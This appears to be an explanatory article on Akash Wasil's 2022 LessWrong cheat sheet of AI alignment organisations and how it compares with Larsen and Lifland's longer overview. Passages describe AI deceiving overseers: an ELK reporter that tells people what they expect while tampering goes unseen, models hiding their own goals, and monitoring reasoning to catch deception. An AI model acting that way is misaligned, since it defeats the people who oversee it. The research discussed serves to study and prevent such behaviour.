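# The 2022 "Alignment Org Cheat Sheet"

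## What the cheat sheet says and how it was made

Akash Wasil's *Alignment Org Cheat Sheet* is a short post on the online forum LessWrong, published on 20 September 2022. It describes people, organisations and training programmes working on AI alignment, with about one sentence on each. Thomas Larsen, an alignment researcher, helped edit it and shares the byline. Wasil could draw on a much longer survey of the field, Larsen and Eli Lifland's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, posted there on 29 August.

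### The field in September 2022

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. The word "technical" distinguishes it from work on law and policy. In September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, few outsiders had heard of the field. Most people in it wanted to learn how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can, before anyone built one. Their approaches varied widely. Some wrote papers on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, while others trained language models to summarise text.

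A research agenda is a line of work with a shared problem and method, and it may belong to several groups or to one person. Its theory of change is the account of how the work should lead to the intended result. A newcomer had to learn each group's agenda and theory of change, and find out which groups did capabilities work (work that makes AI systems more powerful) alongside their safety research. OpenAI and DeepMind did, and Wasil notes in their entries that this made them controversial.

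Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier helped create what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started the site in 2009. LessWrong was described on an older About page as a community "dedicated to the study of human rationality", with a side interest in technology and the long-term future. The AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for the technical posts, opened in 2018.

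On LessWrong itself, those posts appeared among posts on unrelated topics. GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for the site, lists seventeen posts for 20 September 2022. One is a question about which nutrients a person needs for daily energy, and another is about cryptocurrency exploits. The cheat sheet is on the same list, a four-minute read with 70 points from readers' votes and eight comments. News of alignment groups was similarly scattered. The day before, PIBBSS had advertised for a project manager, and a self-described "noob" had written up the presentations at SERI MATS. PIBBSS and SERI MATS are both training programmes on Wasil's list.

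*Understanding AI alignment research*, a systematic analysis from June 2022, tried to collect the field's writing in one place. Besides papers and forum posts, it gathered 23 books, 420 newsletter summaries, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 582 wiki entries and 372 full-length manuscripts that had never been posted to the usual preprint server. It found rapid growth between 2012 and 2022 and very mixed forms of publication. This left readers with a lot of material and no obvious place to start.

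Larsen and Lifland opened their overview by complaining that no good source existed on who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. Three weeks later, summaries did exist, including theirs, but Wasil complained that many were "long and detailed".

### How Wasil made it

LessWrong authors often begin with a note on how far to trust what follows. Wasil described his "epistemic status" as "Exploratory" and said he spent about six hours on the cheat sheet. That averages about 15 minutes for each of the list's 23 lines, or less after subtracting the time spent on the opinions at the end. The 2022 overview took about 75 hours.

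According to a note on contributions, Wasil wrote the post and Larsen "helped edit + discuss". The opinions and first-person statements are Wasil's unless otherwise noted. He also thanks Olivia Jimenez for comments. Lifland is not credited.

Wasil lists his sources as the overview, "various primary sources", conversations with alignment researchers, and an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI on how various plans miss the hard parts of the problem. Some of the cheat sheet is therefore a summary of other people's summaries. That is not a serious fault in a six-hour exercise, but it makes agreement between the cheat sheet and the overview weak evidence that either is right. Wasil also kept editing after publication, and revised the line on Anthropic when an employee of the company objected to it in the comments.

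He chose the people and groups he thought "most promising or popular" rather than trying to cover everyone, and he admitted a bias towards those he knew best.

### What is in it

The list has two parts. The first, on researchers and research organisations, has 15 entries. Nine are organisations or teams: Aligned AI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Conjecture, DeepMind's alignment team, Encultured, MIRI, OpenAI and Redwood. The other six cover eight individuals: Yudkowsky with Soares, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant with Abram Demski, Tamera Lanham, and Vanessa Kosoy. Entries are in alphabetical order, with people listed by first name. OpenAI's entry is about as long as one for a researcher working alone.

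The most common topic in these entries is interpretability, the attempt to work out what is going on inside a trained model. In Anthropic's entry, this means studying which parts of a neural network are involved in which kinds of thinking. ARC's entry is about building a "reporter" that would translate an AGI's thoughts into terms people can understand, and Hubinger's is about tools for detecting a model that deceives its trainers. Wentworth, Garrabrant and Demski, and Kosoy are described as theorists who want to better understand what an agent is before anyone tries to align one. OpenAI's plan starts with human feedback, then moves to AI systems that help people give better feedback, and then to systems that help with alignment research itself. Encultured hoped to build a popular video game in which companies could release their AI systems to see whether they caused havoc. The entry for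 Yudkowsky and Soares is about explaining to other people why their plans will probably fail.

Wasil writes nearly every line as if the group were speaking, starting with "Let's". The whole entry for the Philosophy Fellowship is: "Let's support experienced philosophers who want to tackle conceptual problems in AI alignment." Lanham's begins "Let's interpret current language models by prompting them to 'think out loud'", and goes on to propose eliminating models whose reasoning turns out harmful. The form suits a cheat sheet because each line has to give a small theory of change, stating what the group would do and usually to what end.

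Wasil invented the voice, though, as the MIRI entry shows. In it, the imagined institute says that its variety of agendas makes it hard to sum up in one sentence, then adds, "please keep in mind that we're not particularly excited about these research agendas". An organisation would be unlikely to put that line on its own website. Elsewhere Wasil puts his own remarks in brackets, as when he admits that he is unsure what Garrabrant and Demski currently work on.

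The "one sentence" entries also vary widely in length. Excluding the closing notes in brackets, the research entries run from 15 words for Garrabrant and Demski to 64 for Conjecture, whose sentence lists six aims. Ten of the fifteen have a "see" note with further reading, usually something the person or group had written. The entries for Conjecture, DeepMind, Encultured, MIRI and Redwood have none.

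The second part, on training and mentoring, has eight lines for seven programmes:

- AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course
- MLAB, for engineers who might go on to Redwood or a similar organisation
- ML Safety Scholars, which taught basic machine learning and the ways it could serve alignment
- the Philosophy Fellowship
- PIBBSS, for social and natural scientists
- Refine, for people who might come up with "weird new agendas", whom it deliberately shielded from some outside opinion
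- SERI MATS, which paired junior researchers with mentors and has two lines

The cheat sheet gives SERI MATS two lines because Wasil thought its mentors had different goals. Some wanted to train junior people to think for themselves and find their own ideas, while others wanted interns to help with their existing research. An applicant's summer could therefore differ a lot depending on the mentor. SERI MATS is the only organization that Wasil splits this way.

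Wasil closes by saying he wishes the list were longer. He expects a complete list would not be many times longer, and he argues that the field urgently needs more people and perspectives.

### From exercise to reading list

The only reason Wasil gives for writing the cheat sheet is that it was "an exercise", with the goal of describing key people and organisations in a sentence each. He does not present it as a guide to job applications. The closest he comes is at the end, where he invites readers to message him or consider the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, if they want to contribute to AI safety research but don't know what to do, or are curious about funding. So he did have newcomers in mind, but he does not direct them to any of the groups he describes.

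Readers soon treated the post as an introduction. One commenter had "been looking for something like this", and another thought the entries would make good starting points for learning about the organisations or discussing them. A newcomer's guide to technical AI safety linked to the post that November. A December thread on the best introductory overviews also linked to it, as did a similar thread in February 2025.

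On 15 February 2023, Wasil included the cheat sheet in *Leveling Up*, a LessWrong "sequence" (an ordered set of posts) published under his username, Orpheus16. He expected the sequence to be most useful to junior alignment researchers with up to about two years' experience. The cheat sheet is ninth of the eleven posts and the 2022 overview is last. Most of the others give advice, covering traps that new researchers fall into, qualities that mentors value, and heuristics for choosing a project. Wasil warned that he had cherry-picked the posts and relied on his own writing. He referred readers who wanted content knowledge to two courses instead, AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alignment 201.

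The placement connects the cheat sheet more closely to career decisions than the post itself does, since someone choosing a project or looking for a mentor may well be about to apply somewhere. But it is not a recommendation to apply somewhere based on the list.

### Wasil, Larsen and Lifland

According to TechCongress's undated profile *Akash Wasil*, he was a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, funded by the National Science Foundation, and worked on technology-based mental health programmes until he learned about trends in frontier AI. He then turned to technology policy and national security. He has worked at the Center for AI Safety, the Center for AI Policy and Control AI, and with research groups that advised on federal AI policy. Lawfare's *Akash Wasil*, also undated, lists him as a senior research associate at the Center for International Governance Innovation.

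According to the notes to the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen*, Larsen studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Michigan. After graduating he went through SERI MATS, later called MATS, and then worked for a time as a researcher at MIRI. Both have entries in the cheat sheet, so Wasil had an editor with inside knowledge of at least these two. The Center for AI Policy's *Thomas Larsen* adds that he did contract work for OpenAI, which also has an entry.

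In 2023 Larsen left research for policy and co-founded that centre, a Washington nonprofit that pressed the US government to act on national security risks from AI. That October, Larsen (2023) signed a letter to the National AI Advisory Committee as the centre's executive director.

Lifland was a forecaster with a background in machine learning. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where he and Larsen now work, credits him with co-creating TextAttack, a tool for generating text that causes language models to make mistakes, and with earlier work on the research assistant Elicit. He also co-founded Sage. About five hours after the cheat sheet was posted, he and Sage announced a website on LessWrong where people could practise their judgement under uncertainty.

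Lifland and Larsen have since become known for scenarios, detailed stories of how AI development might go. They co-wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025) with Kokotajlo, Alexander and a fifth author. In it, AI systems automate AI research and become superhuman within a few years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled making the first draft in early 2024, with Larsen joining around the middle of that year.

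Their next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out on 9 July 2026, with Larsen as first of six authors and Lifland as fourth. It proposes an international deal that would make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In *Plan A*, published the next day, Larsen (2026) set out research he hoped others would take up.

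Lifland has continued to work on forecasting. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their estimates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland and Larsen are both listed as mentors at MATS (MATS, *Eli Lifland*; MATS, *Thomas Larsen*), where Larsen was once a trainee.

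## What one sentence keeps and leaves out

A list of one-line summaries can be judged on accuracy, meaning whether each line is true of the group it describes, and on coverage, meaning whether the right groups are on the list. Readers challenged the cheat sheet on both in the comments. Accuracy was harder to settle, because a sentence with nothing false in it can still mislead through what it puts first or leaves out.

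### A line that compresses well

Wasil's sentence on ARC is about thirty words long. It describes a "reporter" that has to translate an AGI's thoughts, answer people's questions honestly and be smart enough for the job. The idea comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long technical report that starts with an imaginary vault.

The vault holds a diamond, and an AI operates the machinery that protects it. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect next. People rate these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose videos rate well. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera could produce a video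 that looks just as good as one that stops a robber.

To get that video right, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, and the problem is extracting that information. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output on the same network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it only about cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A "human simulator" predicts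 what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. When people are right about every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and score the same. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to spot, in which case the simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the training cases ever make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

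Wasil keeps the reporter and both things it has to do. "Translate" fits because ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. He leaves out the human simulator, so his sentence doesn't explain why this is a research problem. A reader of his sentence alone might think ARC could train the reporter by grading its answers. The phrase "smart enough" doesn't prevent this misreading, because a human simulator can also be very smart.

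ARC took the part the sentence leaves out seriously enough to offer prizes for work on it. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which followed the report, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that survived all of ARC's known counterexamples. ARC described the problem as "unsolved in the worst case" and suspected that better data would not be enough and that a solution would have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

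Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved something close to that suspicion in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. If the feedback contains errors with a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent ends up imitating whoever gives the feedback. The theorem for correct feedback rules out only a guarantee, so an honest agent may still be the more likely result, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the translation problem that Wasil's line mentions.

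Even this line describes a project better than an organisation. The cheat sheet omits a second strand of ARC's work that Larsen and Lifland list, Beth Barnes's attempt to measure how close language models were to being able to seek power successfully.

### Groups with no single agenda

ARC was easy to summarise because it had two or three researchers and one famous problem. To describe DeepMind's alignment team, Wasil relies on Rohin Shah, a member of the team. It contributes to various projects and lets individuals follow their own directions "rather than having a unified agenda". Larsen and Lifland describe it in much the same way, but they too had heard from Shah and corrected their account.

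The line accurately describes how the team works but leaves out what it works on. The overview describes several DeepMind projects that the cheat sheet doesn't mention, including debate as a way of aligning AI, a method for finding agents in data, and examples of systems that learn the wrong goal in training and keep pursuing it in other settings.

Without its jokes, Wasil's summary of MIRI is that the institute supports researchers with a variety of agendas, which is nearly the same as the summary of DeepMind. A reader couldn't tell the two organizations apart from these summaries, although they did quite different work. Larsen and Lifland class MIRI as mostly conceptual and DeepMind as a mixture of conceptual and applied, and they describe MIRI's approach as mathematical research into goals and agency.

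MIRI loses less than DeepMind from being summarized in one sentence, because other entries on the list cover related work. Wasil mentions that MIRI funds Hubinger, Demski and Garrabrant, who have entries of their own. The overview also puts Kosoy's work under MIRI, along with the institute's efforts to explain its pessimism, which are the subject of Wasil's entry for Yudkowsky and Soares. Four of his six entries for individuals therefore fill in what the MIRI line leaves out, at least for a reader who knows that these people belong together. No other entries do this for DeepMind, whose alignment staff, 20 to 25 people according to the overview, all share one line.

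Wasil describes SERI MATS in separate lines for two kinds of mentor, which is more accurate than a single sentence averaging them would have been. But both lines are labelled only "some mentors", so a reader can't tell which mentors each line describes. There might have been room for names, since a commenter on Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), published eight days after the cheat sheet, thought that SERI MATS had about six mentors and 31 fellows that summer.

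Redwood's line misplaces the emphasis. Wasil first mentions its training and managing of engineers "to support ARC (and other alignment researchers)", and puts its own work on adversarial training and interpretability after "while also". The overview describes only that research. Redwood was trying to train a language model never to continue a story in a way that injured someone, as practice for ruling out worse behaviour in later systems. It was also trying to fully understand how some small models worked.

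Wasil gives no source for Redwood's supporting role. He may have learned of it in conversation, and it could well be true. But Larsen and Lifland counted 12 to 15 research staff at Redwood and three researchers at ARC, and a newcomer would be unlikely to guess from the cheat sheet that Redwood was the larger organisation and had its own research programme.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The longest exchange in the comments began when Zac, an Anthropic employee, objected that Wasil's line on the company missed the point "pretty badly" and left out most of its work. At the time, the line covered only interpretability and building larger models to tackle problems that would emerge closer to AGI.

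Zac supplied a replacement of four sentences and more than 110 words, which he called "necessarily a little longer". In his version, Anthropic aims to get as much practical experience of building safe AI as it can without making things worse, for instance by advancing capabilities or contributing to a race. It invests in interpretability because even modest success would help detect risks before they became disasters. It trains models close to the cutting edge to see where safety methods such as human feedback succeed and fail, and to study the new abilities that appear as models grow. It also shares information with policymakers and tries to set an example for other laboratories. Zac added that Anthropic was hiring and that Tamera Lanham had recently joined, so Wasil could add her agenda to the company's.

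Wasil thanked him for the details but did not see how the original missed the point, and said he wanted the descriptions to be "pretty jargon-free". He still edited the line, which now has 42 words, to say that Anthropic builds larger models partly to test methods and understand new phenomena. He also added a link to Zac's comment. He would not adopt the claim that Anthropic did all this without speeding up the race. He accepted that this was the company's goal, but called the claim "a debated claim about Anthropic's work", not an objective fact. He also asked which of Anthropic's policy projects were most promising, but got no answer in the thread.

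Everything in the original line was true, but Zac was right that it left out something major. Larsen and Lifland open their section on Anthropic with its training of a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The cheat sheet covers that work only with the words "test methods", which Wasil added after the complaint. Although an employee is a good source for what a company intends, they are a poor source for its effect on the race. Larsen suspected that Anthropic's published work on how performance grows with a model's size was speeding up progress in capabilities, and he wanted the company to publish less.

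Defending brevity was reasonable, since readers who wanted 110 words on each group already had the overview. The case for plain language is weaker, because Wasil did not use it consistently. He leaves "adversarial training" unexplained in Redwood's line and "simulacra theory" unexplained in Conjecture's. In Kosoy's, he does define "regret bounds", which compare how well an agent does with how well it would have done if it had had access to its environment beforehand.

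Wasil also handled the debate over capabilities unevenly. The line for Anthropic has no warning like the bracketed ones for OpenAI and DeepMind, although Wasil had just told Zac that Anthropic's role was open to "legitimate debate". A reader who skipped the comments would conclude that two of the three companies training leading models were controversial and the third was not. Wasil had to put the warnings in brackets because a sentence that begins "Let's", written as if the group were speaking, has no natural place for criticism of that group.

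The smaller complaint, about AGI Safety Fundamentals, is easier to judge. Wasil describes the course as an introduction to "basic concepts in ML, AI, and AI safety". A commenter who evidently worked on it replied that this overstated the machine learning, which was limited to one week of very basic material, and that nearly everything else was directly about alignment. Each item in Wasil's phrase is correct, but listing the three together suggests that they get equal attention. Someone who already knew machine learning might have skipped the course for that reason, and a beginner might have signed up mainly to learn it. Cutting one word would have fixed the problem, but Wasil left the line as it was.

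### Who is missing

Wasil chose groups by how promising he found them, how popular they were and how well he knew them, so it is hard to tell which of these explains an omission. One commenter asked whether there was a reason for leaving the AI Safety Camp out of the training programmes, but nobody replied.

The cheat sheet leaves out the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley. In McAleese's 2022 count, CHAI has an estimated 25 technical researchers, the most of any named organisation. The cheat sheet also leaves out the Center for AI Safety, which has ten, but it has lines for two programmes the center ran, ML Safety Scholars and the Philosophy Fellowship.

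The nine organisations that Wasil included had about 95 of the 277 technical researchers in McAleese's table, which is about a third of the total and nearly half of those who worked at a named organisation. The estimates are rough (the range for CHAI alone is 5 to 50), but they suggest that Wasil's list covered much of the field despite his bias towards familiar organisations. It covered universities less well. The overview had the same gap, but a smaller one.

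### Wasil's bet on the size of the field

Wasil would bet that a complete list would not be ten times the size of his, or even five times, especially with "a reasonable quality bar". Five times his 15 research entries is 75, and five times all 23 lines, including training programmes, is 115.

The best figures for checking this came three years later, in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), published that September. McAleese estimated the technical field at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and 600 in 2025. An FTE is one full-time job's worth of work, so two half-time researchers make one. There were 67 active technical organisations in 2025, and the founding years McAleese gives imply that 39 of those on the list existed by the end of 2022. Whether Wasil wins depends on what earns an entry:

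| What earns an entry | Entries in 2022 | Multiple of Wasil's 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Each technical organisation | 39 | 2.6 |
| Each technical or non-technical organisation | 64 | 4.3 |
| Each technical organisation, plus each researcher outside them | about 119 | 7.9 |
| Each technical FTE | about 300 | 20 |

If only organisations count, Wasil wins comfortably. He still wins if the count includes policy and advocacy bodies, which he never set out to cover, even though this counts four organisations twice. The 67 technical organisations of 2025 would also have fallen short of 75. A stricter comparison would leave out his entries for individuals and divide the 39 by his nine organisations, giving a multiple of 4.3, which is much closer to the threshold.

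McAleese probably missed some groups. A commenter from CHAI pointed out that the method finds people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out several Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another name. The same commenter put CHAI's own technical staff at 18 FTEs, while McAleese's table lists ten. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, noticed that McAleese kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the current count of researchers might be too low by 50 to 100 percent.

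Applying that correction to organisations would turn 39 into between 59 and 78, and at the top of the range Wasil would narrowly lose at five times. But McAleese attributed part of the rise to a change of method. The newer model uses each organisation's present staff count for every year since its founding, which inflates the figures for the early years.

Counting people changes the answer. The table's total of 119 includes about 80 researchers whom McAleese had found in 2022 outside the named organisations. If each of them gets an entry, Wasil loses at five times but still wins at ten. However, many of the 80 were students or were in programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine, and Wasil gave separate lines only to people with a recognisable agenda of their own. About half of the 80 would have had to meet that quality bar for the list to pass 75 and Wasil to lose at five times. At one entry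 per FTE he loses at ten times as well, though the list would then be a staff directory.

Wasil offered the bet because he kept meeting people who believed that many researchers were already working on AI safety. The headcount is a more direct test of that belief than the length of any list, and it mostly supports him. Other estimates of the technical field that McAleese collected in 2022 were even lower, at 100 to 200 people. One of them, by Benjamin Todd, assumed about ten groups of about ten researchers each, and that number of groups is close to the nine organisations on the cheat sheet.

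## How it differs from Larsen and Lifland's overview

Wasil recommends the 2022 overview, in the cheat sheet's introduction, to readers who want more than a sentence on each group. Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on it, more than twelve times as long as Wasil spent on his list. Larsen wrote roughly 85 percent of the text, mostly during his summer at SERI MATS. Lifland wrote the rest and helped with editing and structure. They thank Wasil, among others, for comments.

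### What the overview contains

Larsen and Lifland's overview has a 24-row table near the top that gives each approach's problem, method and size. For Tamera Lanham's project, the problem is deception, the method is to have an AGI reason in ordinary language while an overseer reads along, and the size is about one person working for a summer. Larsen and Lifland put question marks beside details they were unsure of, such as the problem Redwood addresses and Anthropic's headcount.

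After the table, each approach gets a longer section, often with a paragraph on its motivation and nearly always with an opinion. The opinions are Larsen's unless marked as Lifland's. The sections vary a lot in length, which Larsen and Lifland attribute to how much they knew about the work, not to its quality or quantity. Larsen says he hadn't read all of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI and didn't know what Conjecture's interpretability methods were. He declined to comment on Sam Bowman's research because he didn't understand it well.

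An appendix compares the groups in two charts. The first places them by how hard their leaders seem to think alignment is, and by how far they would hand the work to AI instead of solving the problem directly. The second sorts twelve of them by type of work. MIRI, Wentworth and ARC do mostly conceptual work, which means thinking about how to align powerful AI. Conjecture, Encultured, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and Ought do mostly applied work, experimenting on existing systems. Team Shard, CHAI and DeepMind do both. Larsen then gives his own view of the problem, including an estimated 80 percent or so chance that the first safe AGI will need more than a year of extra development to make it safe.

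| | Cheat sheet | 2022 overview |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per entry | About a quarter of an hour | About three hours |
| What an entry contains | One sentence on what the group would do, often with a link | Problem, method and size, then a longer section that often covers motivation |
| Who is included | Nine organisations or teams and eight individuals | 24 approaches, including those of four academics |
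| Where judgement appears | In the choice of entries, notes in brackets and closing remarks | In a signed opinion on nearly every approach |
| Training programmes | Eight lines of their own | A mention, at most, usually under the organisation that runs them |

### Who appears in only one of them

Thirteen of the overview's 24 rows have no counterpart among the cheat sheet's research entries:

- the Center for AI Safety, which used papers, benchmarks and contests to interest machine learning researchers in the risk of catastrophe
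- CHAI, whose founder Stuart Russell wanted AI systems to be uncertain about what people want, so that they would defer to them
- the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studied game theory in order to prevent futures with enormous suffering
- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, for a group that modelled what an AI has an incentive to do
- the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), which lent engineers to promising agendas that had little institutional support
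- Ought, which built the research assistant Elicit
- Team Shard, a small group studying how rewards shape values in people and in AI systems
- Truthful AI, a project on standards and datasets to stop models from lying
- Steven Byrnes, who asked how to align an AGI that learns as a human brain does
- four professors with their own labs: David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman

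The overview covers all fifteen research entries in Wasil's cheat sheet, as well as research groups that the cheat sheet leaves out. Eleven of the fifteen have their own rows, and the other four appear in the section on MIRI.

The cheat sheet's main addition is the training programmes. Larsen and Lifland describe Refine in their section on Conjecture, and they mention ML Safety Scholars and the Philosophy Fellowship as projects of the Center for AI Safety. They name PIBBSS only in a closing list of groups they hadn't summarised, and SERI MATS only as the place where Larsen wrote the post. AGI Safety Fundamentals and MLAB have no entry. A newcomer who wanted to study alignment would have found more options in Wasil's eight lines than in the much longer overview.

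### OpenAI and Encultured in both posts

Wasil's line on OpenAI lists the plan's three steps in order but doesn't explain why the second, using AI to help people give better feedback, is necessary.

Larsen explains this with the example of an AI that makes a move so clever that nobody can tell whether it is good. People can't usefully reward or punish what they can't judge, so human feedback alone stops working. Jan Leike, who directed OpenAI's safety team, considered this the core difficulty of alignment. OpenAI's answer was a hierarchy of AI systems that help to supervise one another, with people at the base. The team was testing early versions of this with models that summarised books or criticised their own output.

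The overview is also more specific than Wasil's bracketed note about why OpenAI was controversial. Larsen and Lifland say OpenAI had 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers. Larsen says the company's "dominant effect" was faster progress in capabilities, which he thought was bad because it left less time to solve alignment.

He also had two technical objections. The plan dealt almost entirely with outer alignment, which means choosing a training goal that matches what people want, and offered little against a model that hides different goals of its own. It also needed AI to improve slowly, because a system that quickly made itself superintelligent would leave no period in which it was both useful for alignment research and safe to use.

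Larsen explains in a footnote why he was excited about Conjecture's plan to automate alignment research but not about OpenAI's. He says Conjecture meant to use only language models trained to predict text, without the reinforcement learning that might give them goals, while OpenAI's method would create agents, with all the risks of agents. Lifland, who generally liked automating alignment research, also preferred Conjecture's version for this reason. The two plans look much the same on the cheat sheet, because Wasil's lines for both companies mention using AI to help people with alignment but not how the companies would train it.

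The difference is smaller for Encultured, which was planning its video game with about three people. The overview's table describes its method only as "Video game", which is less informative than Wasil's sentence. But the overview's longer section gives a motive that the cheat sheet lacks. Andrew Critch of Encultured worried that several developers might reach powerful AI at about the same time and skip safety checks for fear of losing the race. A shared test that made bad behaviour visible might help them hold back, and building it would not speed up AI itself. Larsen doubted that the game would work, because he expected the serious failures to appear only once a system was too powerful to stop. He thought it might be very helpful if progress were slower.

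### Opinions that readers could argue with

Larsen and Lifland describe their opinions as independent impressions, many of them easily changed, and say they are much less certain after considering other people's views. Larsen wrote most of the post as a trainee mentored by Wentworth, one of the researchers it assesses. That is a good reason not to treat his verdicts as expert ones, but he usually gave his reasoning, and sometimes his numbers, so readers could see which step they disagreed with.

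Lifland's opinion of Ought is the clearest case. He had worked there, and he was fairly optimistic about using its tools to speed up alignment research. He was much less optimistic about its larger ambition, which was to make AI developers supervise the process by which a system reaches an answer instead of rewarding good results. For this to prevent a catastrophe, he thought, three things had to happen. Systems trained that way had to compete with ordinary ones all the way to AGI (10 percent). They had to be substantially better aligned while remaining as capable (3 percent). And Ought had to build AGI itself or strongly influence whoever did (1 percent). Each figure assumes that the previous steps have succeeded, so the chance of all three is their product:

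10% × 3% × 1% = 0.003%, or about one in 33,000.

One commenter questioned the last step, arguing that every alignment group has to influence whoever builds AGI. Even DeepMind's own alignment researchers have to persuade the rest of the company to adopt their work. If so, the condition lowers the odds for every group and should not count against Ought alone. Lifland gives the three figures separately, so a reader can change one and recalculate the product. With 5 percent for the last step, for example, the product would be 0.015 percent, or about one in 6,700.

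Small differences of this kind can involve a lot of money. Lifland valued his 0.003 percent at $17 million to $167 million, using a proposed price for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). At the same price, a chance five times as large would be worth roughly $85 million to $835 million. He did not do this calculation for any other group, so we can't use it to judge whether Ought was a better or worse bet than the others. The 3 percent is also open to doubt, since his main support for it was that success at that step "feels unlikely to me".

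Another reader challenged Larsen's argument about suffering. Larsen put the chance of the outcome that CLR mostly worried about below 1 percent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at about 70 percent, and concluded that CLR's problem was not worth prioritising. The reader replied that even if CLR's outcome was 70 times less likely, it could be several orders of magnitude worse. Choosing which to prioritise also requires an estimate of how bad each outcome would be.

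Stated assumptions also make it easier to update an old opinion. Larsen gave Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory less than a 10 percent chance of connecting with modern AI in time. He based this on a median of about ten years until AGI and said he would be far more optimistic if there were more time. Lifland's median was then 25 to 30 years, so anyone who shared it had grounds to rate Kosoy's work more highly. Lifland now expects AI able to replace a company's researchers as early as 2027, so the same reasoning now counts against Kosoy's work.

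Opinions like these can also keep newcomers from forming their own. A month after the cheat sheet, in *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, Wasil recommended that people start with at least a week or two of research without much contact with others, so that they form views before other people's ideas "anchor" them. The cheat sheet fits this advice better than the overview, which gives a verdict after nearly every description. But one of the exercises Wasil lists in the same post is to mark which arguments in a piece of writing one accepts and which one rejects. The overview is good material for that, whereas the cheat sheet has few arguments to mark. The order in which someone reads the two may therefore matter more than which one they choose.

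### The missing academics and other corrections

The two men expected to make mistakes and hoped to benefit from Cunningham's Law, the internet maxim that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.

Krueger, who ran a lab at Cambridge, wrote that the main thing missing was academic groups such as his. He called this "a pretty glaring oversight", though not a surprising one on LessWrong, and named other groups at Berkeley, MIT, New York University and Toronto. Larsen apologised and added a disclaimer. Lifland agreed that it would be great to include many of these groups. He said he had meant no malice in leaving them out, but knew little about what most of them were doing or why. He invited academics to send in short descriptions of their own.

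That offer annoyed another commenter, who thought professors must find it frustrating to have their work left out and then be asked to explain it when it was already published. The commenter suggested that a summariser could start with their papers, which had thousands of citations. Larsen had tried reading academic papers and websites for about two hours, and found that he could summarise the work quickly but had difficulty telling why anyone was doing it. The overview's title included the "why" as well as the "what", and academic papers rarely explain how a result is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. Someone replied that the field should judge research by its technical content rather than its motives, since some of the most relevant work came from people who weren't thinking about existential risk. Another commenter pointed out that academics had just as much trouble getting through the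 many forum posts, and that some of them regarded the posts as an echo chamber.

The table largely reflects Krueger's suggestions. He had named all four academics in it, including himself, and had also suggested the FHI group. These entries still show the difficulty Larsen described. In Krueger's section, for example, Larsen says he isn't sure of the motivation for the research and offers a guess.

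The cheat sheet has nothing like the size column in Larsen and Lifland's overview, which usually gives a group's headcount and starting date. Larsen added the column after a comment from Adam Gleave, a board member of FAR who also supplied the post's description of that organisation. Gleave noticed that the amount of detail about a group bore little relation to its size. DeepMind's alignment team had more than 20 people and many years of work, yet its write-up was if anything less detailed than that of Team Shard, a few people who had been working for a few months. He suggested adding staff numbers, the groups' ages and perhaps funding to the table.

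Thomas Woodside, who had worked at the Center for AI Safety since it began, thought the overview's description of the centre was fairly good for an outsider's. It prompted him to write out the centre's theory of change, and Larsen revised the section and sent readers to Woodside's comment. Wasil's line on Anthropic later prompted an employee to give a similarly fuller account. Insiders could also report unpublished work. Larsen had complained that Anthropic's work on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless didn't address the core problems, and a commenter replied that the company was working on one of them but had not published the results.

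### How readers used the overview

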